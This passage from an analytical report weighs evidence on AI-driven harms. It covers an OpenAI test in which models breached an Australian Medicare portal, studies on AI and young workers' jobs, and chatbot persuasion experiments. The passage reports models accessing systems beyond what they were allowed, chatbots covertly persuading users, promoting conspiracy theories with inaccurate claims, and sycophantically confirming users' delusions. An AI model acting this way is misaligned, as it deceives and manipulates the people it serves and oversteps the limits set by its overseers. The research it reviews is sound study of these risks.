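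OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs. The company then waited 29 days before emailing a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so they read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

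On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, alerted the public that OpenAI models had accessed another company's systems during a test. Officials therefore knew that this could happen, but they did not know that it had already happened to the government.

It is unclear whether the first 54 days count as neglect, since that depends on whether OpenAI could reasonably have found the breach sooner. The next 29 days are easier to judge, because the company knew about the breach by then and could have sent an email. It has admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

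OpenAI and the government responded quickly once the breach became public. OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), and the government ordered departments to review outdated computer systems, as CNA reported in *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate and that the government's procedures worked for attacks by malicious hackers but did not suit this new kind of incident. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but this did not oblige AI companies to report such incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on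 Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Did neglect make the harms grow?

| Case | Delay before correction | People affected | What forced the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | 10 years after the lawyer's advice | 43,753 recognized victims | Journalists, parliament and eventually the courts |
| Robodebt | Over 4 years after the scheme began | More than 400,000 | The Federal Court |
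| Facebook in Myanmar | About 5 years after the first warnings | Nearly 725,000 refugees, from several causes | Outside pressure, including from UN investigators and journalists |
| Medicare portal | 83 days from breach to notification | No known access to personal records | OpenAI's own review |

In both benefit schemes, the number of victims grew because the government kept applying the same bad rule to more people. That is serious, but less alarming than the growth described in the escalation argument, where one harm makes the next one worse. If a scheme wrongs 100,000 people a year, stopping it a year earlier spares 100,000 people, whether it has run for two years or ten.

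Within families, one harm did lead to others. In the Dutch case, parents could lose their home because of a debt, and some also lost their health or their marriage. This resembles a polycrisis in one household. But the country as a whole had no similar crisis, and its hospitals, banks and elections kept working. The government's resignation was a normal way of taking responsibility. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, and his party won the election two months later.

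Of the four cases, only Myanmar's included mass killing, and the automated system's contribution is also least certain there. It would therefore be a mistake to count all of those deaths as evidence of what software can do when its harms are ignored.

The Dutch case more strongly supports the claim that institutions can fail together. Suppose an agency, a minister and a court each have a one-in-ten chance of missing an injustice. If they judge independently, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if the minister relies on the agency and the court defers to both, the chance could be close to one in ten. These numbers are invented, but the Dutch institutions did rely on one another. A later parliamentary inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had been "blind" to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary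 committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

AI could make such dependence more common. If an agency, its auditor and a court all used the same model to review a case, they might all make the same mistake. But a model that searched thousands of complaints for patterns might have alerted Dutch ministers years earlier that the problem affected more than a few hundred families.

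People outside the failing institutions eventually forced a correction in both benefit scandals. The courts could order or permit a change because they were still independent enough to overrule the government. Myanmar's victims had no such court, and pressure from abroad came too late for those who had died. These cases suggest that an early warning does little good if nobody with power has to respond to it.

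None of the four harms set off a chain of failures across countries. Refugees from Myanmar put a heavy burden on Bangladesh, but its institutions did not collapse. The two benefit scandals were contained because each depended on one country's rules. AI companies offer the same products in many countries, so harms from those products are less contained. According to the Australian review, OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, have since disclosed comparable incidents elsewhere. A shared fault could therefore appear in many places at once, though this would not make the damage permanent.

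### The harms that left no record

These cases are well documented because they became scandals. Governments don't appoint royal commissions to investigate faulty programs that a clerk noticed and switched off, or that people stopped using. Because the documented cases leave these out, we can't use them to estimate how often neglected harms grow.

The distortion could be very large. Suppose officials ignore faults in 1,000 automated systems. Ten of the faults grow into disasters, and each leads to an inquiry. The other 990 fade away, and researchers write about only ten of them. Anyone who read all 20 accounts would conclude that half of neglected faults end in disaster, when the true figure is 1%.

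Missing records can also hide harms that are still growing. Until 2019, Dutch ministers thought the case the Ombudsman had criticized was isolated and involved 287 parents. The number of recognized victims is now more than 150 times as high, partly because the government compensated people for a wider range of mistakes. If journalists and members of parliament had given up in 2018, the case might now look like a small fault that officials had dealt with. If a harm ever destroyed the institutions that hold inquiries, there would be no inquiry into it.

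A fairer test would choose the systems before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could list every automated benefit system that several governments introduced in a given year and follow each one for a decade, recording its faults, the first warnings and how long each fault went unfixed. The Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard, and that body could collect this information routinely. The second step of the escalation argument would be stronger if many ignored faults kept growing until an outsider intervened, and weaker if most stayed small, since Robodebt and the Dutch scandal would then look like exceptions.

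## How far have AI's effects on work and wealth gone?

Employment is easier to track than faults in government software, because payroll companies and statistical agencies record it every month, whether or not there is a scandal. Up to late 2026, these records show no general collapse in jobs, but they show young people faring worse in the kinds of work that AI does well. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

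### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists call an occupation "exposed" to AI if language models could do many of its tasks or greatly speed them up. Software development and customer service are standard examples.

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from ADP, a large American payroll company. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, but there would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. This shortfall of 19% was up from 15% in July 2025. About half of it reflects growth in other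 occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Employment across all ages in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The shortfall arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, which makes the harm easy to overlook. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The 3% leaves out someone who applied for 50 jobs and got none of them, because that person had no job to lose.

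Graduates' records support the same conclusion. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, ranked college majors by their exposure to AI and compared graduates before and after ChatGPT. For the most exposed majors, such as computer science and accounting, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that about half of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors such as restaurants and retail. The effects shrank as graduates progressed in their careers, but there isn't yet enough data to tell whether they fully recover.

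The pattern also appears outside the United States. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. However, total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, also mentions research that found similar effects on young workers in Britain.

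### What else could explain the shortfall?

Several other things changed at about the same time as AI. Central banks raised interest rates in 2022 and 2023, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work also made it easier to outsource office jobs to countries with lower wages.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for other differences between them.

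| Adjustment | Shortfall for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18% |
| Remote work | 15% |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9% |
| All three | 8% |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the shortfall, which has kept growing long after they peaked. The shortfall also remains when the economists leave out technology companies and computer occupations, so over-hiring in that industry can't be the whole explanation.

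Adjusting for education matters much more. With all three adjustments, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 19% to a gain of about 3%. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so any problem that hit graduates in general could look like an effect of AI. But AI might be hurting graduates because it is good at the textbook knowledge they learned in college. In that case, adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect. A similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree gives some support to this second interpretation.

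The losses among young workers are in occupations where people mostly have Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work. We would expect this if AI were replacing young workers, and it is hard to see why interest rates would produce it. Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the losses.

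The strongest evidence against AI as the main cause is timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used American unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. It then stabilized instead of accelerating. The paper's analysis of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles also found that people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT.

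Something other than ChatGPT must have started this decline, but AI could still have helped continue it. Frank and colleagues mainly examine the years up to 2024, when AI was much less capable. Unemployment records also miss many new graduates because they often haven't worked long enough to claim benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that young workers in exposed jobs had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and have fallen well below it since.

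### Why some studies find almost no change

Some of the disagreement is about which workers to count. Yale University's Budget Lab studies the whole American workforce. In October 2026 it found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, an earlier account of the lab's work, reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed remarkably steady.

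A large effect on a small group could easily go unnoticed in such totals. Suppose 8% of workers are aged 22 to 25 and two-fifths of them have exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall among those young workers in exposed jobs would lower total employment by only about 0.6%, which ordinary economic ups and downs could hide.

Studies also measure different outcomes. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a national household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

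This is compatible with the Census Bureau's results, because a computer science graduate who waits tables counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had already made those years worse, 2026 would stand out less.

The ADP records overrepresent large companies and exposed occupations, and the divergence is smaller in national surveys, so the true national shortfall is probably below 19%. The lack of a clear effect in Denmark suggests that exposure to AI does not have the same result everywhere.

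Using millions of course syllabi, Frank and colleagues found that graduates who had studied more AI-exposed skills earned more in their first jobs and found them faster after ChatGPT came out. This seems to contradict the Census Bureau's evidence, but Frank and colleagues adjusted for students' majors, whereas the Census Bureau compared one major with another. A programmer may do worse than a nurse, for example, but still better than a programmer whose courses covered fewer of these skills.

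Together, the studies make it likely that young people in some jobs exposed to AI have lost opportunities, partly because of AI. They don't establish how much of the loss AI caused, and they don't support the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

### How AI can raise or lower wages

AI affects pay in several ways, which can happen at once.

Displacement happens when AI does tasks that people used to do, so employers need fewer workers for the same output. This lowers wages for workers who compete with AI. Inequality rises if those workers were poorly paid, but it could fall if they were well paid.

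Higher productivity can also create jobs by making a product cheaper. Suppose a company's 100 analysts write 100 reports a month, and AI lets each of them write two. If the lower price raises demand to 150 reports, the company needs only 75 analysts. If demand rises to 300, it needs 150 and may have to offer higher wages to attract them.

Economists' own jobs illustrate how AI could either reduce or increase demand for workers. Jason Furman, who led the White House's Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, estimates that a team of about 10 with AI could now do much of its analytical work. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, says that AI tools he built in two federal offices increased demand for economists, according to EconoTimes.

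New tasks can also replace old ones. About 6% of the workers in the YouGov survey said they had got a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, such as checking that a company's AI complies with the law. New tasks raise wages for people who can do them, which may increase inequality if the necessary training is expensive or slow. *Workforce in motion*, by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that most employment growth in the United States will be in better-paid occupations and most of the decline in worse-paid ones. Only about one in seven of the workers who need to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining.

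Finally, income can shift from labor to capital, that is, from workers to owners, even if nobody loses a job. If a company produces goods worth $100 million and pays $60 million in wages, its workers receive 60% of that value. If AI raises output to $120 million and wages stay at $60 million, the workers' share falls to 50% and the owners get all of the gain.

*Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) argues that AI is already bringing large productivity gains without matching growth in wages. Writing for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% where AI use was high, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while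 top earners had no significant loss. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse: employment diverged, but base pay differed little. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and tips, so the study could have missed some losses in pay. But one study found an effect only on wages and the other only on jobs, so it is too early to be confident about how AI divides income. The $28 billion is also only about 0.2% of what American employers pay their workers in a year.

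### Who owns AI?

Ownership of the computing power behind AI is much more concentrated than its use. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while governments and universities fell behind. About 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough because the data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Still, a few companies clearly have far more computing power than any university and most governments.

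AI use is spreading quickly but unevenly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People in those regions may avoid some early job losses, but they may also miss the productivity gains, and their companies may then lose customers to more productive foreign ones.

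Shareholders receive the profits of AI companies, and the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. AI could therefore widen the gap between owners and workers even if it narrows gaps among workers. It could narrow those gaps because well-paid jobs are often more exposed to AI, though Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, notes that this depends on how people use AI.

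None of this measures how much wealth AI itself has moved. Share prices reflect what investors expect AI to earn, so they can fall sharply if those expectations change. Control of computing power may last longer, because a rival would have to spend enormous sums to match it.

### Does economic harm destabilize countries?

The escalation argument also depends on economic harm damaging politics. AI's effects on employment are too recent and uncertain to test this directly, but economists have studied similar shocks.

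*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) finds that places that faced more of this competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress than places that faced less. Among the harder-hit places, those with white majorities moved toward conservative Republicans, while those where most people belonged to minorities moved toward liberal Democrats.

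Automation seems to have similar effects. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People whose work was more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after adjusting for their views on immigration and tradition.

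*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) is the largest historical comparison, covering more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by 30% on average, so a party with 10% would rise to 13%. The researchers found no similar effect after ordinary recessions. Hardship alone may therefore not be enough to push voters to the far right. People may react more strongly when they can blame somebody for it, or when they think the government has rescued the wrong people.

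A government's response also seems to affect unrest. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth found that when European governments cut spending between 1919 and 2008, riots, strikes and demonstrations became more common, and that economic downturns did not explain most of the increase. This fits the idea that neglect makes a harm worse, though cutting help that people already have may anger them more than failing to offer new help.

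These studies suggest that economic shocks make politics angrier and more polarized, but they don't show that such shocks usually destroy states. People who vote for a radical party are still using democratic institutions, and most governments that lose elections leave office. The evidence on inequality is more worrying. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2025) found that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of elected leaders undermining democracy, even in rich countries. But other weaknesses in a country may explain both its inequality and the erosion of its democracy, and democracies can recover from such leaders.

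People who lose work to AI may also react differently from factory workers who lost their jobs. A closed factory can ruin a whole town, whose voters then share a grievance. Graduates who can't find office jobs live in many places, and some move into other work. But they resemble the frustrated would-be elites whom Turchin considers especially dangerous to a state, because they have the education and contacts to organize.

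### How close are the escalation scenarios?

In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, automation eliminates nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs by 2040 and few new ones replace them. A 40% loss over 15 years means losing about 3.3% of the remaining jobs every year.

The workforce as a whole is still growing in the ADP records. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. That is only about 0.6% a year, and the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. White-collar employment is also 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, but the researchers who calculated this gap say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it.

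For young people in exposed occupations, however, an 11% fall in 43 months is about 3.2% a year, almost exactly the pace in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Her scenario therefore assumes, in effect, that the fall seen in this small group will spread to everyone and continue until 2040. The next group to watch is workers aged 26 to 30. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, their employment is about 5% behind that of their peers in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could be due to chance.

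Ramírez and colleagues expect much less disruption than Kasirzadeh assumes. They estimate that about 11 million American workers (6 to 16 million, or roughly 4–10% of the workforce) may need to leave declining occupations, and they think the economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will soon learn to do the new jobs too, in which case the estimate could be far too low.

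A lack of entry-level jobs could also do damage that doesn't appear in employment figures for years. Today's junior accountants and programmers would be supervising difficult work in the 2030s. If companies stop training them and AI still can't do the senior work, there will be too few people who can. This would resemble the loss of adaptive capacity in Battu's model.

Wealth is even further from the scenario than employment is. Kasirzadeh imagines the richest 0.1% controlling over 70% of the world's wealth. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the richest 10% owned 76%, so in her scenario a group a hundred times smaller would control almost as much.

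## What is AI doing to public information and to people's own judgement?

Kasirzadeh and Bales both count disinformation among the harms that could weaken society. For that to happen, AI has to change the beliefs of enough people to damage institutions. There is now strong evidence that AI can change beliefs, but much less that it has damaged institutions.

### How well chatbots persuade in experiments

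Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults, who each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one side, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

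The average persuasive conversation took nine minutes and moved opinion by about 9 points. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |
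| Training with ten times more computing power | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one that a second model rates most persuasive (open models) | 2.3 points |

Personalization, a major concern about AI propaganda, had the smallest effect. The last method is more worrying because it made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore might not need a leading AI company's cooperation.

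The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and few people can check 20 during a nine-minute chat.

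Opinions about famous politicians are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was over 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had already made up their minds.

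Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Chatbots may therefore be useful for mobilizing supporters even where they convert few opponents.

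### What happens when nobody has to talk about politics

The researchers paid people to take part in these conversations. In ordinary life, a chatbot can persuade people only when an opportunity arises, and they can change the subject or leave.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot can shift people's political views through covert persuasion. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

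The open conversation moved 21 people in 100 toward the chatbot's side on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, while eight weeks of secret persuasion moved about 1 in 100, which could easily be due to chance. On a more sensitive scale of three questions, the secret persuasion probably did have an effect, but only about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The secret chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even people who had at least one of these brief persuasive exchanges changed their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation.

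A simple calculation shows why reach matters so much. Suppose 8% of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot during a campaign, it changes the vote of one in ten of them, and four in ten of those changes last until election day. Then

8% × 10% × 40% = 0.32%

of all votes change. That could decide a very close election, but only if the chatbots mostly favored the same side. The 8% is also generous. It is the share of American adults who told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and most people who ask chatbots about politics want plain facts, such as the date of the vote.

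Velez and colleagues' result is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, in which a company quietly changes a chatbot's instructions. Users of the secretly altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. But the experiment covered a single issue and changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training. A company could attempt something much broader, and people may come to discuss politics with chatbots far more often than they do now.

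### AI-made content in the 2026 midterms

By mid-October 2026, campaigns had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated ads for the US midterm elections, and most of the ads came from Republicans (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). Many of these ads didn't disclose their use of AI, because the rules differ from state to state (Ridout and Franz, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*).

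Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, a Texas Democrat who was one of the most frequent targets of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images), won a Senate seat. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

These results make it unlikely that AI ads have an overwhelming effect, but they can't rule out a modest one. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. To measure the effect on votes, a campaign would have to show AI ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, then compare how the areas voted.

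Foreign governments have also used AI to produce false news. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some legitimate news outlets published the stories, so the operation fooled some editors, but this doesn't show how many readers saw or believed the stories.

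*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that most chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote correctly 92% to 95% of the time, though accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English. In tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, which Ahmed describes, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But most of them couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

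AI could damage trust in elections even if it changes no votes. In the Axios article *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real, which would increase the liar's dividend. Election officials share this concern, according to Bode and Groome.

Public worry about deepfakes doesn't show how much harm they do, and some extra doubt would be healthy. Voters are adapting well if they become more suspicious of fake recordings but still accept genuine ones, and the damage comes when they reject both. Researchers could test this by showing people a mixture of real and fake recordings before and after a campaign full of deepfakes. If people accepted fewer of the real ones afterwards and were no better at spotting the fakes, that would be good evidence of harm.

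### AI can correct false beliefs too

AI's ability to persuade can also help people who hold false beliefs. Earlier experiments had found that a conversation with AI could substantially weaken belief in conspiracy theories. To find out why, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied 2,193 Americans who believed one.

The researchers removed one possible cause of the effect at a time. It persisted when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without using facts or arguments. So even people who believe conspiracy theories seem to respond to good evidence, which is a reason to doubt that disinformation will make a large part of society impossible to persuade with arguments.

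The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure whether a particular conspiracy theory was true. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory, and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favor. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective as this one at both. Participants rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

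But after a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In ordinary life, however, someone who has been misled may never see a correction.

Prevention also worked. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. Some harm remained because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements, for example by leaving out context. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused when told to promote conspiracy theories, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied.

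Whether AI spreads truth or falsehood therefore depends heavily on the companies that build chatbots and the people who write the chatbots' instructions. Developers already have at least one cheap and partly effective safeguard, so a company that used nothing like it would be neglectful in the sense used here.

### Handing over judgement

People may also give up their own judgement when nobody is trying to influence them. *Who's in Charge?* looks for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

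To protect users' privacy, AI systems did most of the reading. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of disempowerment.

| Kind | What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The chatbot repeatedly confirms that relatives and intelligence agencies are stalking the user |
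| Value judgment distortion | The chatbot's moral views replace the user's own | The chatbot calls the user's partner "toxic" and says to end the relationship |
| Action distortion | The user does something that doesn't fit their own values | The user sends romantic messages exactly as the chatbot wrote them |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

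These ratings measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. But some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

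In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because people notice a text message they regret more easily than a mistaken belief.

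This affects whether society corrects harms in time. The Dutch parents and the victims of Robodebt knew that something had gone wrong, and many complained, but someone who is grateful to a chatbot for confirming a delusion will not. Market pressure could encourage this sycophancy, since users in Velez and colleagues' study were less keen on a chatbot that argued against their views.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

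The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over weeks or months, and they studied only one company's chatbot. They checked the AI's ratings against human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other, but this counts a "moderate" conversation that the AI called "severe" as agreement. Because severe cases are so rare, even small errors matter. If the AI wrongly rated 1 in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion.

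There is also no comparison with life before chatbots. Friends call people's partners toxic too, and internet forums have encouraged many people to believe that someone is stalking them. To find out whether chatbots worsen people's judgement, researchers would need to compare chatbot users with similar people who take the same problems elsewhere.

### Do people lose skills?

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students practicing mathematics in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. But in a later exam without AI, they did 17% worse than students who had never had the chatbot. They had apparently used it to get answers instead of learning to solve the problems.

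A second version of the chatbot gave hints instead of answers. Students who used it did far better in practice than those who had worked without AI, and about as well in the exam. The loss therefore came from the way the chatbot worked and was avoidable.

Experienced professionals may lose skills as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish medical centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before the centers introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference.

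Losing a skill isn't always bad. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss becomes dangerous when the technology fails, or when people need the skill to notice that the technology is wrong. The Polish result could be an early sign of the decline that Battu models, but neither study lasted long enough to show whether the skills return with practice.

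### Chatbots and mental health

Many people in serious distress talk to chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or a risk to the user's safety, in about 1 in 300 conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

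These figures do not show that chatbots caused the distress. People had suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot may help some people in crisis, who may have nobody else to talk to late at night.

Chatbots also sometimes respond very badly, as the conversations about stalking show. People can become strongly attached to them, too. Users of Claude who showed moderate or severe attachment most often treated it as a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fluent language gives a strong impression of a mind behind the words, even to people who know they are talking to a machine. If so, an on-screen notice that the chatbot isn't human may do little to protect a lonely person.

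It is still uncertain whether chatbots increase suicide or psychosis in the population as a whole. Individual tragedies can't settle this because they leave out the people a chatbot helped. A better test would be to follow large groups of similar people with different access to chatbots and compare how many in each group needed emergency care.

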